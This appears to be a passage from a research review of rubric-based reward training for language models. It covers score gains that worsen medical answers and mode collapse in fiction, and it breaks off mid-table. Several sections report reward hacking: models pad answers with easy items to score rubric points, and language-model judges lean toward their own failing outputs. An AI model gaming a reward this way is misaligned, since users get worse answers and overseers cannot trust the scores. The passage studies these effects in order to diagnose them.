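Zhou and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt during training, in a method called RuscaRL. They worried that a model can't learn from good answers it never produces, so they used the criteria as temporary hints. If a rubric has seven criteria and the model writes eight answers, the first answer gets all seven as hints, the next gets six, and so on down to none. The hints also fade over time, and are half gone a fifth of the way through training. Each training update treats every answer as a response to the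 plain prompt, so the model learns to write the guided answers without the hints.

The hints helped somewhat. On 500 HealthBench conversations, a model that scored 23.4 before training reached 52.0 with rubric rewards alone and 56.4 with hints as well. But RuscaRL still calculates its reward as a weighted sum, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same decline in medical answers with it as with ordinary rubric rewards.

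### Equal pay for easy and hard criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of that decline to the sum. In its main experiment, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The model's HealthBench score, on criteria specific to each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The researchers also scored its answers on general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer makes an urgent referral clear, and kept these criteria out of training. On this measure, which the paper calls appropriateness, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

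After training, the model's answers were four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a wordy answer.

The paper's explanation starts from the expected reward, which is the sum of each criterion's share of the weight multiplied by the chance that the answer meets it. With equal weights, a ten-point increase in that chance raises the reward by the same amount for any criterion. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning to decide correctly whether a patient needs emergency care, but reminding the patient to drink water takes no such reasoning, so the model can gain those points first. Consistent with this, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of safety disclaimers their model supplied rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent during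 training, while its success on criteria that required a specific statement rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

Before training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested what the reward favored by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
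|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, mention one more item and score higher. A developer can run a test like this on any rubric in advance, including one for fiction.

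ProRubric, in the last column, is the paper's own method. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short description, and adds a clause on what would make an answer fail. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups, with weights in parentheses: recognizing an emergency (59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20).

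The reward is still a weighted sum, but of groups:

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here k is the number of groups, and Wⱼ is the combined weight of the criteria in group j. The verdict gⱼ is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group and avoids its failure clause. The reward for improving on one criterion therefore depends on the others in its group. In a group of three, if the other two each have an independent 50 percent chance of being met, improving on the third adds a quarter of the expected reward it would add if it alone decided the verdict. If the others each have a 90 percent chance, it adds 81 percent, so the model gains most by completing a group it has nearly finished.

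To find out what caused the decline, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives the average of three training runs for each version.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled and trivial ones reduced | 25.3 | 32.0 |
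| Weighted sum, plus one criterion for relevance and scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and better weights hardly helped. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording, which is good evidence that the plain sum does harm. The paper therefore partly corrects Mahmoud and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it. Adding one criterion for answering the question and staying in scope recovered nearly as much as grouping did. Some gain was likely because that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, but the result still supports the idea that the original rubrics had left something out.

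The holistic score, which had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material still earns points, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. One model scored 66.3, higher than the untrained model. It was trained to imitate a published set of answers, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six, and was never trained on a rubric reward. The rubric seems to have worked better for choosing among finished answers than for rewarding new ones, although the quality of the published answers may account for much of the difference.

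### The same reward improved writing

The paper then repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing, with a separate model for each. A judge scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria: whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, contained only useful material without repetition, and separated well-supported claims from uncertain ones. In a further test, two language models compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the training rubric. The last two columns give the share of clear decisions that favored the untrained model.

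| Field | Appropriateness before training | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained over weighted sum | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained over weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

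In writing, training on an ordinary weighted checklist raised appropriateness by 16.0 points. In 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's piece 292 times and never chose the untrained model's. The other eight were ties or decisions that changed with the order of the pieces. GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model's piece 266 times and the untrained model's four times. The two judges agreed about writing even though they disagreed sharply about science. Scores also rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing benchmark.

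This is strong evidence against the claim that rubric training makes writing worse. Zou and Xu object to exactly this kind of reward, and the judges who preferred the resulting writing weren't using the training rubric. If training on the checklist had taught the model to score points while making the piece worse, as apparently happened in medicine, those judges should have noticed.

The result is weaker evidence about mediocrity. The untrained model was small and wrote poorly, so it could have improved a great deal and still have become only competent. Zou and Xu could reasonably reply that they would expect competent, ordinary stories. Just under half of the 200 writing prompts came from the creative-writing benchmark, and the four criteria suit a report better than a story, since fiction rarely has to separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The judges without the rubric considered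 usefulness, relevance, fit and unnecessary length, but had no instruction to look for originality. No human readers took part, and none of the tests measured variety between pieces.

Results from stronger models are mixed. In a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, the weighted sum raised the creative-writing score by only 2.8 points, from 36.0 to 38.9 after rounding. Zhou and colleagues used the same benchmark with a different training setup. Their strongest model scored 74.4 before training with RuscaRL and 74.3 after, but a weaker one rose from 44.5 to 54.2. They also fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-4.1, which brought its creative-writing score to 45.3. Adding rubric rewards afterwards lowered that score to 43.6 but raised the WritingBench score from 62.8 to 66.7. These results hint that rubric rewards may help weaker models most and stronger ones little,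 but none of the studies was designed to test this.

How the verdicts were combined also mattered for writing. In one comparison on a single training run, the model whose judge read the whole checklist and gave one score did 7.6 points better on appropriateness than the model trained with the weighted sum. ProRubric gained 5.8 points over the weighted sum, while grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gained only 1.5, too little to rule out chance. This gives Zou and Xu's objection to sums some support in writing, but training with the weighted sum still improved the model.

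The paper leaves open why writing improved when the other fields declined. Part of the reason may be that naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by only 1.3 points in writing, which could have been chance, compared with 7.3 in medicine. But adding unrequested material with real content raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing and 22.7 in medicine, so the incentive to write more was still strong. The researchers suggest that the writing model may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end, but the reward changed little when they compared the two placements at similar lengths.

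Another possibility, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, is that the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete in medicine but help each other in writing. For example, every extra paragraph delays a worried parent who needs to know whether to call a doctor, while someone reading about a night crossing may enjoy another paragraph about the fog.

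## Why rewarding outputs one at a time can make them alike

The judges who preferred the rubric-trained model's writing compared one piece from each model at a time, so they would have given the same verdicts even if the trained model produced only a few good stories over and over. Training on a reward that scores each output separately can push a model toward such repetition, but only under certain conditions.

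### From scores to probabilities

If training did nothing but raise the average reward, the best policy would write only its highest-scoring output. If several outputs tied for first, any mixture of them would do equally well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. To prevent it, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

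objective = average reward − β × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training has moved the model. Let π₀(y) be the probability of an output y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move a long way for a small gain in reward.

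To find the best policy, imagine giving one output a sliver more probability. If R(y) is its reward, the objective changes at the rate R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate is the same for every output, because otherwise the model could do better by moving probability from one output to another. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

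Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels in the ratio between two outputs, a and b, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to study variety:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a model has four ways to begin a story about someone losing a job: a woman at a kitchen window in the rain, a man who lets his phone ring, an unopened letter on a doormat, and a ferry timetable with one sailing crossed out. A rubric gives half a point for showing a person and half a point for hinting at trouble. All four openings hint at trouble, but only the first two show a person, so those score 1 and the others score 0.5. With β at 0.1, the extra 0.5 multiplies the probability of each of the first two openings, relative to each of the last two, by exp(5), or about 148.

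Now suppose the judge is also biased toward the window and gives it 0.1 more than the rubric would. The table shows the best policy with and without this bias, for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| Opening | Before training | Rubric only, β = 0.1 | Rubric only, β = 0.02 | With bias, β = 0.1 | With bias, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 40% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 78.3% | 99.5% |
| Phone | 30% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 21.6% | 0.5% |
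| Letter | 20% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Timetable | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0 | under 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Chance that two stories share an opening | 30% | 51% | 51% | 66% | 99% |

The rubric alone makes the stories more alike because it nearly eliminates two of the four openings. But however weak the penalty, the rubric leaves the window and the phone at their original ratio of 4 to 3. Only the judge's taste changes that ratio. The opening it favors has a moderate advantage under the stronger penalty and appears in nearly all the stories under the weaker one. So a coarse checklist, which gives many stories the same score, should in theory preserve the variety among those stories.

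*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, since the optimum leaves some probability for every output the starting model could write. That is true, but the probability can be tiny. With the bias and the weaker penalty, about one story in 43 trillion would open with the timetable. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.1, the value of a single line of dialogue in the ferry rubric, makes one of two initially equally likely outputs about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

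An unusual opening can also displace the others. Suppose the judge doesn't favor the window, but a developer adds an originality bonus that raises the timetable's score to 1.1. With β at 0.02, the share of stories that open with the timetable would rise from 10 percent to 95 percent. A criterion for originality can therefore make a model's stories uniform, because each story earns the bonus no matter how many others begin the same way.

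This can also happen without a rubric. Xiao and six coauthors (2024) found a similar problem in training with reward models based on human preferences. They call it preference collapse because, in extreme cases, the trained model virtually disregards what a minority prefers. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer the window to the phone, and a model is initially equally likely to write either. In the usual reward model, the two rewards differ by log(60/40), about 0.41. With β at 1, the best policy uses the window 60 percent of the time, matching the readers' preferences. With β at 0.1, it uses the window 98 percent of the time.

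### Small gaps in a group of eight

Real training approaches this optimum in steps and often stops before reaching it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, uses the advantage described earlier, which is the reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose seven of eight stories score 0.8 and one scores 0.7. The average is 0.7875 and the standard deviation is 0.033. The lower-scoring story gets an advantage of −0.0875/0.033, or −2.65, and the others get 0.0125/0.033, or 0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each difference from the average about 30 times larger.

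As in the earlier example, the size of the gap cancels out, so when seven stories tie and the eighth scores lower, the eighth always gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the same point with a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which gives −2.47 instead.

Rubrics are more susceptible to this effect than pass-or-fail tests. If every reward is 0 or 1 and a group of eight contains both, the standard deviation is at least 0.33. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing by it enlarges an advantage by a factor of about three at most. Rubrics allow partial scores, so the standard deviation can be much smaller. If seven stories meet all 30 criteria of an equally weighted rubric and the eighth misses one, the division enlarges the difference about 90 times.

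The calculation itself doesn't favor ordinary stories. If a single unusual story scored slightly above the other seven, it would get +2.65, which would push the model strongly toward something it rarely writes. If the gaps come from a judge's random errors, the pushes will tend to cancel out over many groups, though they make training less steady. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that these noisy updates are worst on prompts where the rewards differ least. But if the judge marks the timetable down slightly every time, the pushes will all go against it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leave out the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO also leaves it out.

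If all eight stories get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt about which to prefer. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) treats these groups as wasted training data, which they are for someone trying to raise scores. They don't reduce variety, though, because a checklist that every story passes no longer pushes the model toward any of them. A developer who adds finer criteria so that the model can keep learning also creates new score differences, which the division then enlarges.

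### Why ties can break anyway

In theory, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. They tried several penalty strengths and repeated the training from different random starts. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored before training.

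Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model gets more practice on what it already writes often. In a simplified model of training, the push on each output is its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward, without the division. In the example of the four openings, the average reward before training is 0.85, so the window and the phone both have an advantage of 0.15. The window's push is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 and the phone's is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The window's lead grows although the two have the same score, and the larger lead gives it a still larger share of the practice.

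A KL penalty gives the training objective a single best policy, which keeps equally rewarded outputs at their starting ratio. Training that followed this objective exactly for long enough would bring the phone back, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they say that collapse is inevitable even with the penalty. But with a small β, the pull toward the starting ratio is weak, and a developer may stop training long before it has any effect.

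Chance can also favor one of two equally likely openings. Eight draws split evenly only 27 percent of the time, and otherwise the opening that comes up more often gets more reinforcement. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory. Someone draws a ball from an urn of colored balls, then returns it with another of the same color. Early luck makes one color more common, so later draws favor it, and the final mix can be very lopsided.

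The model may also never try rare outputs during training. An opening that it has a 1 percent chance of writing will be missing from about 85 percent of groups of 16 outputs. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this selection bias, because training is more likely to reinforce correct outputs that were already common.

These mechanisms have nothing to do with taste, so they could make a model's stories uniform without making any of them mediocre. Their effect in practice seems to vary a great deal. In experiments that used reward models instead of rubrics, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO cut a model's average number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while GX-Chen and colleagues found a drop from only 4.01 to 3.96 with a different model.

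### Raters who prefer familiar text

Some evidence suggests that raters do prefer familiar writing, though the judge's taste for the kitchen window was an invented example. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, calls this preference typicality bias and argues that it is a basic cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. The idea draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

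To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then used two base models, which have had no training as assistants, to estimate how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating when its predictability relative to the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

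In a second test, the researchers used four sets of preference data to measure how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Five base models did so 52 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-4 supplied all the preferences in one of the four sets, so only some of the preferences came from people.

*Verbalized Sampling* then adds the bias to the reward:

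R(y) = true quality + α log π₀(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Among outputs of equal quality, the second factor is the same, so training only raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the ratio of the window's probability to the phone's grows from 4:3 to 16:9. If β falls to 0.02, the power is 6 and the ratio is 5.6:1. Unlike a preference for windows in particular, this bias always favors whatever the model wrote most often before training, so it could make stories both more uniform and more ordinary.

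The paper's estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used in this formula directly, though they look large. They come from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, and the rewards aren't on a rubric's scale of 0 to 1. The test also doesn't rule out that the raters were recognizing quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a clear answer may be easier to predict because it is clear. HelpSteer also measures helpfulness, which is quite different from which of two stories readers like.

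Later work on fiction found only a weak preference of this kind in people. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by AI on 11 qualities, including originality and surprise. They compared the ratings with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. People rated less predictable stories slightly lower, and the strongest correlation was −0.23. The language model's ratings also fell as perplexity rose, on all 11 qualities. They fell moderately for originality and novelty, though one might expect less predictable stories to score higher on both.

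*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that language models give predictable text higher ratings than people do, whether or not the models wrote it. The judge in rubric training is usually a language model, so typicality bias could affect the reward even if human readers had none.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's own writing predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, first on example answers and then on preferences. At each stage, the models picked the better story in each of 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its untrained version's. The data can't rule out an increase of about five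 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

That result doesn't show that judges are free of the bias, because it measures only what training added. One of the untrained judges already had a slight bias toward predictable stories. But two other results in the paper weaken the case for typicality bias as the main cause. Training on example answers made the models' stories 9 and 25 percent less surprising, as measured by an outside model, and later training on preferences barely changed this. If preference data caused most of the narrowing, most of the drop should have come during preference training.

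Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce good stories that were hard to predict, so that they could test judges on stories of equal quality. They raised the randomness of a model's word choices and searched its ordinary output for unpredictable stories. Both methods turned up stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a river had disappeared centuries ago, but a paragraph later it had only just been erased from a map. The two researchers then compared eight pairs of stories blind and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. This sample is too small to prove much, but an apparent preference for familiar stories may partly be a preference for coherent ones.

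Other researchers treat typicality bias as one explanation among several. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it beside "sharpening", in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favored. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) treats typicality bias as a root cause and cites a finding that variety survives training on examples and disappears during preference training. That finding fits typicality bias better than Nik Khah and Bahreini's results do, though predictability and variety are different measurements.

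### What is particular to rubrics

Training can make a model's writing less varied even without a rubric or an outside judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded writing models for producing text to which an earlier copy of the same model assigned high probability. A model maximizes that reward by always picking the most likely next word, and the models drifted toward stock phrasing and less varied text. Yet one model's score for literature and arts on WritingBench rose from 63.1 to 64.6, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the loss of variety.

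Most of the conditions that make outputs alike are therefore common to many kinds of reward.

| Condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| An output's reward doesn't depend on how many others resemble it | Any reward given to each output separately |
| The penalty is weak compared with the gaps in reward | Any such reward |
| Common outputs get more practice and rare ones go untried | Any training on the model's own samples |
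| The judge consistently prefers one of several equally good outputs | Rubric judges and reward models, but not exact tests |
| Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges slight gaps | Rubrics and reward models, and to a small extent pass-or-fail tests |
| A criterion names a particular feature, such as dialogue | Mostly rubrics |
| The same criteria recur across many prompts | Mostly rubrics |

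The last condition matters because the formulas above deal with one prompt at a time. They can explain why a model gives a hundred users the same story about losing a job, but not, by themselves, why its stories about weddings, shipwrecks and lost dogs would also begin at a kitchen window. For that, the same preference has to apply across many prompts. It can come from a criterion that developers put in thousands of rubrics, or from a judge's taste if the same judge scores everything.

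Such tastes can still affect scores when the criteria are yes-or-no. The judge can't give an opening an extra 0.1 for charm, but its taste can sway its answer in doubtful cases. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and the judge is two percentage points more likely to say yes to each when a story opens at the window. Those stories then score 0.02 higher on average. With β at 0.02, training makes the window opening 2.7 times as likely, relative to the phone opening, as it was before, and with β at 0.001, nearly 500 million times as likely.

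One such bias, self-preference, remains in yes-or-no judging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs passed particular tests, a question that running the code would settle. Eight of the 12 were significantly more likely to wrongly mark a failing program as passing if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20 to 1, although it made few mistakes overall. On HealthBench's medical criteria, where verdicts are more subjective, six judges were too lenient with their own answers compared with other models' answers, and four were too harsh.

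Pombal and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. They didn't study fiction or train a model on the judges' verdicts. If such a bias extends to style, a model in training could score higher by writing more like its judge, and several models trained with the same judge might become more alike.

Rubrics also have an advantage for variety. A judge who gives marks out of ten can separate stories that a short checklist would leave tied, and some of those distinctions will reflect taste. On quality, however, both Gunjal and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* favored a single holistic mark over a sum of verdicts. The scoring rule that produces better individual stories could therefore produce less variety. Neither paper measured how much the outputs resembled one another.

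## Whether trained models' creative writing became more uniform

Training makes language models' stories more alike, even without a writing rubric. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons of the same model at successive stages of training. It is much harder to tell whether a rubric adds to the effect, because the teams that trained models on writing rubrics mostly scored stories one at a time.

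### The same names and the same lighthouse

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Eleven words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, with little difference between models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the lighthouse as a setting, and the jobs of clockmaker and librarian.

These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all current models have probably trained on. Lighthouse stories are a small part of the fiction in post-training data, and much of that fiction involves copyrighted characters or adult content. A few examples may therefore have had a very large effect. The finding is about words, and two stories about a clockmaker called Elias can still have different plots.

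### Variety at each stage of training

Developers usually post-train a base model in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning.

The makers of Olmo 3, an open model, publish a copy from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter copies write 16 stories for each prompt. They estimated how many different stories each set effectively contained, from 1 if all 16 had the same meaning to 16 if they had nothing in common. The base model scored 6.9, and two fully trained versions scored about 2.6.

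A language model also judged the trained versions' stories better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. So the same training can improve each story and make the set more uniform.

The stories' wording, however, became more varied. In one trained version, a measure of how many different words and phrases the stories used rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that variety had increased.

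The two trained versions lost variety at different stages. The table gives changes in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 kinds of task, including story writing.

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

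The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the variety the Think model had lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters as much as the method, though the two versions differed in more than the number of sources.

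Reinforcement learning had little effect here, but its rewards came from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Copies of the base model that skipped the earlier stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Reinforcement learning seems to leave a model's stories much as they were when it never scores them, but this is little evidence of what happens when it does.

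Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a similar loss in a larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a public website. They cut each story off partway through and had the model continue it five times at each stage of training.

On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. That ratio fell to 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning and to about 0.5 after preference training. Comparing one model with a magazine's hundreds of writers would be a little unfair on its own, but the model's five continuations of a single opening also became more alike. By the end of training, their variance was around 40 percent of the base model's.

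The fully trained model also continued stories in nearly the same style, whichever collection they came from. The human collections were up to 0.61 apart on a measure of the distance between styles, while the model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. The formulas for a single prompt can't by themselves explain this uniformity across many prompts.

Individual stories also became flatter. Conflict appeared in about 20 percent of the sentences in the human endings, 47 percent in the base model's and 7.5 percent in the fully trained model's. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13 to 45 percent with training, compared with 29 percent in the human endings. These changes might make a story dull, but Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge the endings and make no claim about quality. They also can't say which part of the training was responsible. Raters may prefer conventional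 endings, for example, or the style of practical answers may spread into fiction.

Larger models may lose more variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that models converge on generic narratives as their size and the amount of post-training increase. Each story is closer to an individual human story than before, but the set is less varied than a set of human stories. Giving a model all the earlier stories before it wrote the next one helped only a little. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also finds that the loss worsens with size, and attributes it to supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. This is evidence against explaining the loss by reward alone, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward.

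### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from the same finished model and from different ones. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software then scored the similarity of each pair of answers, from near 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for identical ones.

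In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river. If separate models give the same answers, a user can't get much more variety by asking several of them.

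But a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to different requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but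 the models' answers still exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a second, smaller group of metaphors, in which time is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 percent, so the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggests. However, time was an unusually favorable example for showing uniformity, since it was among the least varied of 12 topics in new answers from 15 other models.

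Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred people might mostly make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The Hivemind study can't show that training caused the similarity either, because it doesn't include earlier versions of the models. Its second half is more relevant to rewards. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores agreed less with the ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations shrink when the ratings vary less. But if a judge gives different scores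 to answers that people would rate equally, training on those scores will favor one answer even though people don't prefer it.

### Rewarding the expected word

The reward for a model's own confidence, which pushed writing toward stock phrasing, directly favors predictable text. Wang and colleagues, who tested this reward, had a panel of three language models pick out the exceptionally well-written sentences in 10,000 pieces. The reward gave these sentences an average score of −1.11 and the others −1.08. Scores nearer zero are better, so it slightly favored the ordinary sentences.

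Their correction adds credit for words that good writing makes more likely. Let p be the probability of a word according to a model fine-tuned on good writing, and q its probability according to the same model before fine-tuning:

reward = log p + k(1 − p)^λ × log(p/q)

The numbers k and λ control the size of the correction and how quickly it fades for words that are already very likely. Suppose both are 1. A word with a probability of 0.9 before and after fine-tuning gets −0.11, all from the first term. A word that rises from 0.05 to 0.3 gets −1.20 from the first term and 1.25 from the correction, so its total is 0.05, higher than the first word's.

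With the correction, the well-written sentences averaged −0.80 and the others −0.93. One model scored 67.8 on literature and arts, compared with 64.6 under the confidence reward. Wang and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the next word fell more slowly during training. They didn't report whether whole stories were less alike, and the Olmo results show that stories can be alike even when their wording varies.

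*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports a similar decline in the variety of story plots. Even when models were trained with methods meant to preserve variety, their stories became less varied in type of opening and in emotional arc, or how a story's feelings rise and fall. Researchers had usually tested such methods by comparing words or overall meaning.

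For example, a hundred stories could have different characters, settings and vocabulary but all begin with someone alone and end in quiet acceptance. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies slight preferences hidden in the reward. This would work like the invented judge's preference for kitchen windows, except that the preference here is for a type of plot, which a measure of similar wording can easily miss.

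### Three models trained on writing rubrics

None of these studies were designed to test a writing rubric, but three other teams trained models on such rubrics, and all three report better writing.

| Model | Rubric | Role in training | Creative writing score, before and after | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubicon | More than 10,000 rubrics, some general and some for one request | Choosing data, reward | 77.8 to 81.9 | Language models |
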